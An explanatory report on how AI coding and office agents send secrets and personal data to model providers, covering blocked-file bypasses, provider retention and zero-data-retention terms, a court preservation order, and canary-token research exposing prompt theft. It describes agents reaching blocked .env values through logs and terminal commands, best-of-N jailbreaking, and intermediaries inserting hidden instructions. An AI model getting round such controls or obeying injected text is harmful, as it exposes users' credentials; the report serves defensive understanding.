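Suppose a developer blocks `.env`, which holds the database password, in both the permission rules and the sandbox. The agent runs the project's tests, which fail because the program can't read its own settings, so the developer exempts the test command from the sandbox. The program now loads the password, fails to reach the database and writes the connection string, including the password, to a log. No rule stops the agent from reading the log, so it can open the file to find out what went wrong. When it does, it sends the password to the provider in its next request.

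Every control in this example worked as configured. The developer had protected a file, but the program copied the password out of it. Roy could not find a way to prevent this with the controls available to an ordinary user, because none of them can distinguish a read by the compiler from a read by the agent that started it. A second account could run the build and return only "pass" or "fail", but the agent would then lose the error messages it needs to correct its work. Blocking the log would also remove those messages. The alternative is to keep the readable password out of the program, for instance by giving it a substitute.

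Personal data is even harder to contain by blocking files. A company may block its agents from reading the customer table, but a customer's address may also be in a support ticket, an error report and a spreadsheet someone exported for a meeting.

The client software may add values from a blocked file to the context without the agent requesting the file. Knostic cites a discussion thread in which values from `.env` appeared in Claude Code's internal reminders despite deny rules. This evidence is second-hand, and Knostic has a product to sell.

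### What Cursor and Anthropic have changed

Cursor has strengthened its defaults, according to its documentation. In *Cursor does not ignore files in .gitignore*, a thread on the company's forum, a staff member explained that the default ignore list applied only to indexing, which prepares a project for search, so the agent could still open the files. Cursor's current help page, *Ignore files*, lists `.env` among the files ignored by default and says the agent cannot read ignored files.

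The same page warns that terminal commands and MCP tools may still read them. In *env Content is Being Captured With Command*, a user of a December 2025 version reported that the agent had used a command to get the contents of `.env`, and staff replied that the ignore list could not block the terminal. In *cursorignore blocks file read and bash commands, but not the Grep tool*, a user found that by February 2026 the list blocked some terminal commands, though inconsistently, but not the agent's search tool.

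Claude Code has gained stronger controls, but users have to set them up. *Claude Code Sandboxing* describes settings that either keep credentials from sandboxed commands or give the commands a placeholder and insert the real value later. Without these settings, a sandboxed command can read the files where SSH keys and AWS credentials are usually stored. The sandbox is off by default, according to course slides from UT Austin.

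A line in `AGENTS.md` alone therefore still provides no enforced protection in Claude Code. In Cursor, the default list should now stop the agent from opening `.env` directly, but the agent may still be able to print the file from the terminal.

### Tests of agents doing office work

The tests described so far concern programmers and their keys, but Baek and colleagues studied a wider range of work. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea ran this evaluation, which covered twelve ordinary tasks, such as welcoming a new employee, booking a flight and writing a public help page. The data was realistic but invented, and no attacker was involved. Each institute built its own test environment and ran three unnamed models ten times on every task, for a total of 720 runs. Another model then judged each run against a list of yes-or-no questions about whether the agent had done the job and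 handled the data properly.

Seventeen runs hit a limit and did not count. Of the other 703, 189 (about 27%) met every criterion for both correctness and safety. Most failures were partial, and every model met at least 80% of the applicable safety criteria on every set of tasks. Some agents completed a task correctly but still failed on safety. In one task, a pushy customer with a late delivery asks for the supplier's name and prices, which the agent is not allowed to reveal. In the Singapore institute's runs, two of the three models did everything this task required every time, but neither ever met all the safety criteria.

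These figures measure whether the agent reveals sensitive data to people who see its output, such as customers, colleagues, partner companies and readers of a public page, not what reaches the model provider. In the employee task, the agent works from files that contain personal passwords, health information and an API key, and it passes if it leaves these out of the welcome email. But the agents used the models through APIs, so whichever company ran the model had already received everything the agent read.

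The study does treat unnecessary retrieval as a risk, and an agent that retrieves less also sends less to the provider. But the two measures can differ, as one disagreement over scoring shows. An agent had to summarise a list of software issues and remove the sensitive details, but it read only the titles. The judging model rated this safe. A human reviewer objected that the run had not tested whether the agent could remove the sensitive details, because it never saw them. For someone worried about the provider, the judging model was right, because the agent could not have sent details it never read.

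The 27% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often agents send sensitive data to a provider, and an agent could pass every test while sending all of that data.

### Traffic counts

How often an agent sends a secret depends partly on how many secrets are in the files it can read. Kenney and colleagues cite a scan of 69.6 million public code repositories by GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding exposed secrets. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 4.61% of them. Secrets may well be more common in private repositories, where agents do much of their work, because the owners do not expect strangers to read them.

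The most widely repeated figure is a 93% rise, which *Sensitive Enterprise Data Uploads to AI Models Double in a Year* (Palmer, 2026) presented in June as growth in the sensitive data that employees upload, or try to upload, to AI tools. The figure comes from Zscaler (2026), a company that sells cloud security, including DLP, and it covers all data, sensitive or not. Zscaler reported in January that its customers, about 9,000 organisations, sent 18,033 terabytes of data to AI applications in 2025, 93% more than the year before.

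Zscaler counts sensitive data separately. Its *ThreatLabz 2026 AI Security Report* (2026) gives 410 million DLP violations for ChatGPT between June and December 2025, an annual increase of 99%. Palmer's headline is therefore roughly right for ChatGPT, although the 93% does not support it. Zscaler defines a violation as an attempt to send sensitive information that its policy stopped, so if the tool works as described, the provider did not receive the data. The count excludes sensitive data that got through because the software failed to recognise it or had no rule against it.

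Of the tools in these figures, Codeium, a coding assistant since renamed Windsurf, is the closest to an agent. Over the year it had about a third of ChatGPT's traffic but well over half as many violations as ChatGPT, at 242 million. This might mean that coding tools pick up more secrets. It might equally be because Zscaler counts source code as sensitive, and people use coding assistants to work on source code.

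Counts of blocked requests are also a poor measure of what agents do. Because an agent resends its history, a single password can trigger the same alert many times, and a client that retries a blocked request may add another violation with each attempt. But one request can also contain a hundred customer records. Zscaler's totals do not separate text that people typed from files that agents collected.

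### Surveys

BlackFog, which sells software to stop data leaving company devices and to control AI use, commissioned a survey of 400 IT security decision-makers, half in the UK and half in the US, at companies with more than 500 employees. Mitchell (2026), in *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*, reports that 47% had experienced sensitive data exposure through an AI tool. Of those, 77% said a company-approved tool was involved. That is roughly 145 people, or 36% of all respondents.

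The 77% is a share of organisations. *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools* (Coker, 2026) presents it as a share of incidents, but the survey does not support that, because a company with ten incidents may have had only one that involved an approved tool. The figure also does not show that approved tools are riskier, since employees probably use them more and security teams can see their use more easily.

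Respondents to the survey decided for themselves what counted as exposure. One may have counted a salary sheet sent to a provider under a proper contract, while another may have counted only data that reached the public. Some exposure may also have gone unnoticed. According to Mitchell, only 48% could produce any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools, so many of the 53% who reported no exposure may have had no means of detecting it.

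In the only reported result that deals directly with agents, 56% of respondents said that agents acting for employees fell outside their organisation's existing controls. The share was 70% in technology and telecoms. This suggests that many of these companies would not know how much data their agents send, though the result does not measure that amount.

*Security pros reckon the biggest AI risk comes with an employee badge* (Markovic, 2026) reports that security teams polled by the publisher O'Reilly worried more about employees leaking data through AI tools than about AI-assisted phishing. Their concern may be justified, but it is little evidence of how often leaks happen.

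Neither Zscaler nor BlackFog reports how many distinct secrets and personal records an organisation's agents send to a provider in an ordinary week, which is the number the organisation would most want to know. An organisation could use Roleke's method to find out, by logging its agents' outgoing requests during real work, removing the repeats and counting what is left. It would then have to protect the log, which would hold a copy of every secret in those requests.

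## What providers keep, and what zero data retention covers

After answering an agent's request, a provider can delete the request or keep a copy. How long it keeps a copy depends mainly on the account type and the model, and sometimes on a setting in the request. A provider can promise not to train on people's data and still store it, though people often take the promise to rule out both.

### Retention, training, human review and abuse monitoring

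Retention means that the provider stores prompts and responses after delivering the response. Training use means that the provider uses the text to build later models. Human review means that an employee or contractor reads the text. Abuse monitoring means that the provider looks for customers who use a model to do harm, such as by breaking into computers, and it often relies on a log of recent requests.

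A thief or a court can obtain a stored copy of a password. A reviewer may see the password, and a model trained on it might repeat it to a stranger.

Opting out of training may not stop a provider from storing or reading a user's data. OpenAI does not train on API data unless the customer opts in, but by default it keeps prompts in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. For personal accounts, OpenAI lists four reasons why staff or contractors may read a user's content: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to provide support, to handle legal matters and to improve its models. Opting out of training removes only the last of these. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, if the company's safety systems flag a conversation, it can use that conversation to train models that detect misuse, even if the user has refused training.

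OpenAI also sells controls that separate these practices. Modified Abuse Monitoring keeps a customer's text out of the abuse logs, but features that need storage still store it. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores the text in encrypted logs but bars its staff from reading it unless the law requires them to.

### Terms by account type

The table shows the default terms for OpenAI's and Anthropic's main account types. The retention periods come mostly from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and its API documentation, and from two Anthropic pages, *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization's data?* for businesses.

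| Account | How long the provider keeps prompts and responses | Training | Flagged content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Yes, unless the user opts out | Longer if security or the law requires it |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | For a period that the customer's administrators control, then up to 30 days | Not by default | Longer if security or the law requires it |
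| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs, plus whatever a feature stores | Not by default | Longer if needed to protect OpenAI's services or other people |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years if the user allows training | Only if the user allows it | Up to 2 years |
| Claude Team and Enterprise | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Not without permission | Up to 2 years |
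| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Not without permission | Up to 2 years |

Anthropic keeps its safety software's scores of flagged conversations for up to seven years. Administrators of a Claude Enterprise account can set their own retention period, counted from a chat's last activity, according to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*.

Few of these documents carry a fixed date. OpenAI's API documentation mentions a shutdown in September 2026, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* covers models from November, so both are recent. OpenAI's help pages show only how many days ago they were last changed, and the two Anthropic pages on storage have no date. The Enterprise and Edu row relies partly on a statement OpenAI published in June 2025. A customer who depends on any of these terms should save a copy or, better, get them into a contract.

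Anthropic's pages are also inconsistent in places. For consumers who don't allow training on their data, Anthropic gives a 30-day retention period for Claude Code, but its general consumer page describes chats as kept until the user deletes them. For the API, one page gives a 30-day limit, while according to another, Anthropic does not keep conversation content by default for most models. Both API statements could be true if Anthropic usually deletes prompts well before the limit, but 30 days is the safer planning assumption for customers.

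An organisation on a business plan may have copies that last far longer. Anthropic's Compliance API gives an organisation access to records of how its members use Claude. The transcripts it captures from Claude Code sessions on users' machines stay in storage for six years unless the organisation has set a shorter period. A security team may want these records for investigations, but any password in a transcript would be stored for just as long.

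When a Claude user gives feedback with the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic stores another copy of the whole related conversation for up to five years. It keeps transcripts sent with Claude Code's `/feedback` command for the same period. Claude Code may also ask for permission to upload a session transcript after a satisfaction survey. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for up to six months. It removes known patterns of API keys and tokens before upload but leaves source code and file contents as they are, so a database password that looks like an ordinary word would probably remain.

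### Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft

A customer who buys Claude through a cloud company may be subject to Anthropic's retention terms or the cloud company's, depending on which company is the data processor.

| Where the customer gets Claude | Processor | Retention terms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Same as Anthropic's own API |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon's |
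| Google Cloud, version that Anthropic manages | Anthropic | Same as Anthropic's own API |
| Google Cloud, version that Google manages | Google | Google's |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | Anthropic's, with retention set for each Azure subscription |

AWS customers can use Claude through either of two services that run the same models, but Amazon's retention terms apply only on Bedrock. Who holds a team's prompts therefore depends on which service it uses. Anthropic does not train on prompts that reach Claude through any other company's platform unless the customer has agreed to provide them.

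### What zero data retention covers

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider agrees not to store prompts and responses after processing them, with stated exceptions. The provider still receives the full context, and customers normally cannot check whether the provider deletes it.

Zero data retention (ZDR) is available only to some customers. OpenAI must approve each customer, who can then apply ZDR to a whole organisation or a single project. Anthropic's sales team arranges it separately for each organisation, so a company that sets up a second organisation does not automatically get ZDR there. Neither company offers it to consumers. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that ZDR never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go or Pro plans.

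Even a business with ZDR can easily send data outside it. Anthropic's standard arrangement does not cover the chat apps that come with Team and Enterprise plans, Claude for Excel, or the Claude Console, where developers manage their API accounts and try out prompts. A developer might paste a prompt into the Console to see why an agent failed. If the prompt contains a customer record, Anthropic may store the copy from the Console even though it did not store the one the agent sent.

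Anthropic's *Zero data retention* warns that Claude Code sessions are not covered if the developer uses a personal account or another organisation's API key. Administrators can reduce this risk with settings that require developers to log in to the company's organisation.

Both providers make exceptions to ZDR, but Anthropic's exception for flagged content is much broader. If its automated systems flag a session, Anthropic may keep the prompts and responses for up to two years. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, which check requests for signs of misuse. OpenAI's main exception is for images that its software identifies as possible child sexual abuse material. It keeps these images for manual review because US law requires it to report such material.

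Anthropic's exception may matter most to security teams. An agent that tests a company's own network for weaknesses reads many passwords, and its requests can look like an attacker's. Its sessions are probably more likely than most to trigger a flag, and more damaging to keep.

Many features cannot work unless the provider stores something. The table compares the main ones on the two companies' own APIs.

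| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded files | Outside ZDR; kept until the customer deletes them or they expire | Outside ZDR; kept until the customer deletes them or they expire |
| Conversations stored on the server | Outside ZDR; kept until deleted | Outside ZDR; kept in memory for up to an hour after last use |
| Agents that the provider hosts | Outside ZDR; data kept until deleted | Outside ZDR; transcripts kept until deleted |
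| Batch jobs, which run many requests later at once | Outside ZDR; kept until deleted | Outside ZDR; kept for 29 days |
| Prompt caching | Compatible with ZDR; encrypted computations stored for up to 24 hours | Compatible with ZDR; computations held in memory until the cache expires |
| Code that runs on the provider's servers | Temporary files deleted when the container expires | Outside ZDR; data kept for up to 30 days |

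A request that uses one of these features may succeed without warning, and the data then follows that feature's own retention period. Anthropic tells ZDR customers not to rely on the API to block features that fall outside the arrangement. But for organisations that have set up the API for health data under HIPAA, it generally returns an error if a request includes a feature that their arrangement doesn't allow. In Claude Code on an Enterprise plan with ZDR, Anthropic also disables features that need to store prompts or responses.

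OpenAI's Responses API has a `store` setting that is on by default. When it is on, OpenAI keeps response data for at least 30 days, separately from the abuse logs. For customers with zero data retention, OpenAI treats the setting as off even if the agent's software turns it on. This protects against the common mistake of leaving `store` on, but it doesn't cover files that the same software uploads through a different part of the API.

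A software update can also take an agent outside ZDR. Newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool are not eligible by default because they filter results by running code on Anthropic's servers, and ZDR does not cover that code execution. Someone who upgrades the tool to get better search results could easily miss this change. A developer can restore eligibility by turning the filtering off.

Tools that other companies run have their own terms. If an agent sends a customer's address to a mapping service through an MCP server, a zero data retention agreement with the model provider doesn't affect what the mapping service keeps.

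### Frontier models with their own retention rules

In June 2026 Anthropic began to require data retention for its most capable models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which are generally available, and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, which only approved partners can use. Anthropic designated the first pair on 9 June and the latest pair on 9 November. Prompts and responses for these models are kept for at least 30 days, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. Standard zero data retention is not available for them unless Anthropic expressly authorises it.

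Other Claude models keep their existing terms, and Claude Code does not select a Fable model by default. A developer can't give up their organisation's ZDR just by switching models, because Anthropic's server rejects requests to a Covered Model unless the organisation's settings allow them. An administrator can turn on 30-day retention in one workspace (a subdivision of the organisation's account) and leave ZDR in place elsewhere.

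According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, nobody at Anthropic can read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers can get access in certain cases, such as when safety systems have flagged a conversation, and a log that they cannot alter records each access. The document also says that data from Bedrock stays in Amazon's environment, but a post on Hacker News quotes Amazon's launch announcement as saying that the data will leave AWS's security boundary. Bedrock customers should ask Amazon which statement is current.

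Anthropic's reason for the rule is that some misuse shows up only across many requests. One example is "best-of-N" jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A classifier that sees one version at a time may miss the pattern. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes another example, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in a later one. Either question alone could come from an ordinary administrator.

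Stored prompts can also protect the customer. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some of the misuse it has seen involved stolen customer credentials, and their use is hard to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. A log that contains a company's leaked API key might therefore also help Anthropic notice that someone else is using the company's account.

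Customers still objected, especially in regulated industries. A bank that lets a new company store its data may have to notify its own customers and update contracts. Some customers also restrict who may read certain material, such as privileged legal documents, and could not accept review by a provider's staff. According to Channel Insider, Anthropic had predicted in a risk report that the rule would be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention".

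OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published on 19 August, previewed Private Safety Processing. Automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests, while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. If they find a problem, OpenAI learns its type and severity but does not see the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing the system with early customers. OpenAI's API documentation now lists it as an option.

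In September, Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it is introducing in phases. The software analyses a rolling window of the customer's traffic and sends any alerts to the customer, whose staff can review them. Customers pay their cloud company for the system's storage, but Anthropic charges nothing extra. Until the system is ready, Anthropic is offering some customers ZDR on the Fable models.

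Both systems still depend on a stored record of prompts. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* notes that Anthropic's customers must store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor, but can keep it in their own cloud accounts. If an agent picked up a password, one copy of it is then stored with the customer instead of the provider. The customer has to secure that storage at least as well as the file the password came from.

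The provider also loses some ability to investigate. Unless the customer chooses to share the text, OpenAI cannot tell whether a criminal or a security team doing its job triggered an alert about a possible cyberattack. Sending alerts to the customer works well when an employee misuses the account, but less well if the customer is planning the attack. Neither company's announcement gives the number of attacks that the company could have found only by storing prompts, so it is hard to say how much 30 days of retention improves safety.

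OpenAI's commitment to ZDR is also less firm than its announcement suggests. In its API documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to make models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, after written notice. One version of this, Safety Retention, applies where OpenAI considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then store content that its classifiers flag and have people read it. OpenAI can therefore impose retention on an individual customer, though it has no general rule like Anthropic's.

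### The 2025 preservation order

A court can also override a provider's deletion schedule. The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. In January 2025 they asked the court to make OpenAI preserve all its output logs as evidence of what ChatGPT had produced for users. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked OpenAI whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete.

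The newspapers asked again, and Wang decided that OpenAI still had not said whether it would take such steps without an order. On 13 May, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025) directed the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted". The order applied even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order required OpenAI to keep data from ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and from API customers without ZDR. ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers using ZDR were exempt. The order refers only to output logs, but OpenAI described the obligation as covering chats and API content generally, so the retained data probably included the prompts that agents sent.

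OpenAI stored Enterprise chats, but the court clarified at a hearing on 27 May that the order did not apply to them. ZDR customers were unaffected because OpenAI had no stored prompts from them to preserve. Having nothing in storage gives more protection than a court's exemption, since another judge might decide differently in another case.

OpenAI tried to get the order lifted, but District Judge Sidney Stein refused on 26 June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025). He accepted as a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

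The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which the parties agreed to, released OpenAI from preserving new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not have to keep older data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK, but had to continue preserving outputs from certain accounts that the parties had agreed on.

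In October 2025 OpenAI said it would continue to store a limited set of user data from April to September of that year, with access restricted to a small legal and security team. A 30-day deletion schedule would explain why the data starts before the 13 May order, since OpenAI would still have had prompts from mid-April on that date. If an American company's agent sent a password through a standard OpenAI API account in June 2025, OpenAI should have deleted it in July but may have kept it for much longer.

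The newspapers then sought a different set of chats, a random sample OpenAI had drawn of 20 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024, and the court ordered OpenAI to hand them over. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that the sample did not include Enterprise, Edu, Business or API customers. OpenAI proposed to search for and produce only conversations involving the newspapers, but Wang rejected this and Stein upheld her decision in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*.

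Wang considered users' privacy but found the safeguards sufficient. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three: the number of logs was cut from tens of billions to 20 million, identifying details were removed, and a court order restricts how the parties may use the material. In March she ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs predate OpenAI's introduction of a filter to stop its models reproducing protected books and articles.

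In July 2026 the newspapers suing OpenAI alleged in a motion that it had made evidence impossible to search by deleting or compressing billions of ChatGPT conversations (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They asked the court for financial penalties and other sanctions, according to The New York Times (2026), which is one of the plaintiffs. If courts penalise companies for deleting chats during a lawsuit, providers will have a reason to keep more than their published terms suggest.

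ZDR does not remove this risk completely. Anthropic's terms allow it to retain data where the law requires, even for ZDR customers. The 2025 order concerned logs that OpenAI already created and then deleted, so it did not settle whether a court could make a provider start recording traffic that it never stores.

### One API key in three accounts

Suppose Claude Code reads a `.env` file on 1 December and sends Anthropic the API key for a company's payment service. The developer uses a model without a special retention rule and does not submit feedback. The table shows where copies of the key may remain, depending on the account.

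| Copy of the key | Claude Pro account with training allowed | Standard Claude API account | Claude API account with ZDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that Anthropic stores | Up to 5 years | Up to 30 days | None after the response |
| Computations in the prompt cache | Up to an hour after last use | Up to an hour after last use | Up to an hour after last use |
| Prompts from a session that safety systems flag | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years | Up to 2 years |
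| Transcript on the developer's laptop | 30 days by default | 30 days by default | 30 days by default |

Anthropic stores training data from the Pro account in what it calls a de-identified format. This may remove the link to the developer but leave the key in place, since Anthropic mentions removing keys only for transcripts that users share after a survey. Anthropic excludes raw content from connectors, including MCP servers, from training data, but that exclusion probably does not apply here because Claude Code read the file with its own tool.

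Deleting the session keeps it out of future training but does not affect training runs already started or models Anthropic has already trained. If the developer had refused training, the retention period under Anthropic's terms for Claude Code would be 30 days.

With a standard API account, Anthropic receives a new copy of the key in each request that contains it, so the 30-day retention period starts again each time. If the developer resumes the session on 15 December, Claude Code sends the old conversation again, and the last copy may remain until 14 January.

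Under standard terms, OpenAI would also keep the key in its API abuse logs for up to 30 days. If the agent used the Responses API with storage on, a second copy would stay in the saved response data for at least 30 days. With zero data retention, OpenAI would store neither copy, but encrypted data computed from the prompt could remain in the cache for up to 24 hours.

With the ZDR account, the ordinary copy that lasts longest is therefore the one on the developer's laptop. If the developer had signed in to Claude Code with the personal Pro account instead, perhaps because the company account had reached a usage limit, the Pro terms would apply, and Anthropic could keep the key for up to five years.

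## Whether retention promises hold: canary tests and breaches in 2026

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise about its own storage. It does not prove that no copy exists, because the provider might break the promise or pass the request to a company that never made it. An attacker with access to the provider's servers could also copy a password as it arrives, and would still have it after the provider deleted everything on schedule.

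Customers can't inspect a provider's servers, but they can plant canary tokens in the text they send. A canary token is a fake secret or unique link, and any use of it shows that somebody read the text containing it. In 2026 Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, planted canary tokens in about two million prompts. Several AI companies have since confirmed some of its findings.

### How the Dragos study worked

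Dragos sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November. HD Moore, the company's chief research officer, reported the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026). Moore also created Metasploit, a program that security testers use to simulate break-ins (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*).

Dragos put each secret in only one prompt to one provider, according to Faisal (2026), in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*. If someone later used the secret, Dragos could look up which request had carried it, including the model, the router and the privacy setting. The Amazon Web Services (AWS) keys were real keys to empty accounts, so a thief could log in and look around while the account's logs recorded each step.

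Some canaries give weaker evidence than others because an innocent event can set them off. The table lists a possible innocent cause for each main kind of canary.

| Canary in the prompt | What Dragos could observe | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| AWS key | Attempts to use the key | A security tool checking whether the key still works |
| SSH password | Attempts to log in to a server | None that is likely |
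| Unique web link | Requests for the page, with the visitor's network address | A link scanner, search tool or web crawler |
| Reference to a private code repository | Attempts to download the code | An automatic tool following the reference |

A person who tries to log in with a planted password has almost certainly read it, but a machine that opens a link once may not have read anything else in the prompt.

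Dragos also wanted to know which companies handled a request on its way to the model. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) describes two techniques, which Moore compared to traceroute, a standard tool that lists the machines on a network path. In the first, each request included the web address of an image on a server that Dragos controlled. Any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. In the second, Dragos sent slightly malformed requests. When a company at the end of the chain rejected one, each router on the way back wrapped the error in its own message, so the nested messages exposed the chain.

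Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way and found a system it could not identify in several hundred of them. Such a system may be harmless, such as a proxy the provider rents, but a customer can't have approved a recipient that even the researchers could not identify. The count may be too low, since an intermediary that forwards text without fetching the image or rewriting errors would leave no trace.

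### Attackers at three providers

Dragos found attackers stealing data from three hosting providers, companies that run models on their servers for others to use. The earliest theft dates from mid-July. None of the providers knew until Moore notified them in November.

The largest case involved about 200 AWS keys. Dragos had sent each key in a single request to the same provider, during a few short windows in late October, and the attacker obtained every request Dragos sent in those windows. Dragos concludes that the attacker almost certainly copied real customers' requests too. Dragos could not observe this directly, but the inference is strong because the provider processed its requests alongside ordinary traffic and the attacker had no obvious way to tell them apart.

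What happened outside those windows is less clear. The attacker may have copied traffic only at certain times, or copied it for weeks and used only some of the keys. A canary detects only the use of a secret, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

*OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the attacker tested some keys within hours, listed the accounts' storage and searched two Amazon services where companies keep passwords and settings. The attacker then tried to add new users, which would have preserved access even if the owner replaced the key. The attacker also tried to enable AI models on Amazon Bedrock, perhaps to run them at the victim's expense. The activity produced tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's systems. No security scanner behaves like this, so theft is the only plausible explanation.

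One stolen key stayed in use for three weeks. Dragos sent it on 21 October, and someone first used it the next day. The key would have been worthless to this thief if it had expired after an hour, but monthly replacement might have left it working for most of those three weeks.

Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers from this that the attacker was copying traffic where it first entered the provider's systems. KBY Technologies points out that no provider has confirmed the cause. If Dragos is right, the attacker had the text before any retention setting could take effect.

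However, the requests marked ZDR were stolen in the other two breaches, and the evidence about rejected requests comes from the largest one. The attackers in those two breaches may also have copied live traffic, in which case the providers could have kept their promises, or they may have found stored copies that should not have existed. Moore's comment that "a privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside" is correct if the attackers copied live traffic. If they found stored copies, the flag would have helped had the provider obeyed it.

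Dragos also thinks that one attacker compromised two of the providers, because someone used secrets from both together, almost immediately, from a single rented server. That is reasonable, but both providers could also have sent some requests through the same third company, and the attacker could have broken into that company instead. Dragos found so many unidentified systems on its routes that this possibility is hard to dismiss without the providers' own investigations.

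### Resellers and undisclosed hops

Other people read the planted prompts without breaking into any system. On an open marketplace for model access, sellers set their own prices for answering requests. Dragos found sellers who listed models at the lowest price, turned on request logging and collected the data that passed through.

These sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and tried them by hand, logging in to each password's server as the administrator. The same machine tested several of the planted AWS keys.

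Dragos had sent one of those keys to a different router, and it reached the marketplace because that router was forwarding some of its traffic there without telling customers. The router's operator has told Dragos that it has stopped doing this.

Faisal says routers usually forward requests to the cheapest suitable service. A dishonest seller can therefore easily attract prompts by charging less than the model costs to run, then make up the loss from what the prompts contain. Dragos did not establish that the sellers it caught had this plan, and some may only have been curious. The published accounts describe individual cases, so they don't show how common it is for sellers to read prompts.

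An intermediary can change a prompt as well as read it. Dragos found one seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. These could simply be standard instructions, but any intermediary could add its own commands, and an agent might carry them out on the customer's machine.

### MiniMax and the opened links

Dragos's third finding was that, between July and October, a Chinese AI developer's systems opened the secret links in more than half of the seeded prompts sent to its models. They also opened links from about two-thirds of the requests marked as "no data collection" or ZDR. Dragos's post did not name the company, but Reuters identified it as MiniMax on 26 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données* (2026).

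The privacy settings clearly did not prevent the links from being read. The higher figure for private requests does not show that MiniMax singled them out, because those requests may have taken different routes, some of which may have led to MiniMax more often.

Customers who avoided MiniMax's own service could be affected too. Developers of open-weight models publish them for anyone to run, so a customer can use a Chinese company's model on an American company's servers and reasonably expect that the Chinese company never sees the prompt. Dragos found that prompts sent to US hosts offering MiniMax's models set off the same link-opening system. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Novita, a model host, has confirmed forwarding some requests for MiniMax's models to MiniMax's official API, so MiniMax received the text of those requests.

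MiniMax says a security system automatically opened links in requests from other companies' services to scan them for threats. The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) reports that the company has stopped the practice, deleted the links, and found no evidence that full conversations had leaked. The article describes this as admitting a data breach, which goes further than MiniMax's explanation.

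Scanning links for malicious content is common, for instance in email systems, and could explain why the links were opened, but it does not fit the timing as well. 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, reports that the test links were opened 40 to 130 hours after the requests. A scan meant to protect the user or the model would normally run before the response. A later scan could still look for customers who misuse the service, but that would mean MiniMax had kept the links for days.

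Even by MiniMax's own account, therefore, its systems retained part of the prompt in requests marked ZDR. Providers make exceptions for suspected misuse, as Anthropic does for flagged sessions, but an exception that covers two-thirds of private requests removes most of the promised protection. Whether MiniMax broke an agreement depends on what it had promised the hosts and routers that sent it the requests, since a customer's agreement may have been with one of them instead.

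Scanning does not explain everything Dragos observed. After MiniMax's systems stopped opening links on 22 October, a program on another company's cloud tried to download private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only in prompts sent to MiniMax's models. Dragos also saw unusual traffic from the Moscow region connected to the links, but could not confirm that anyone there had opened them.

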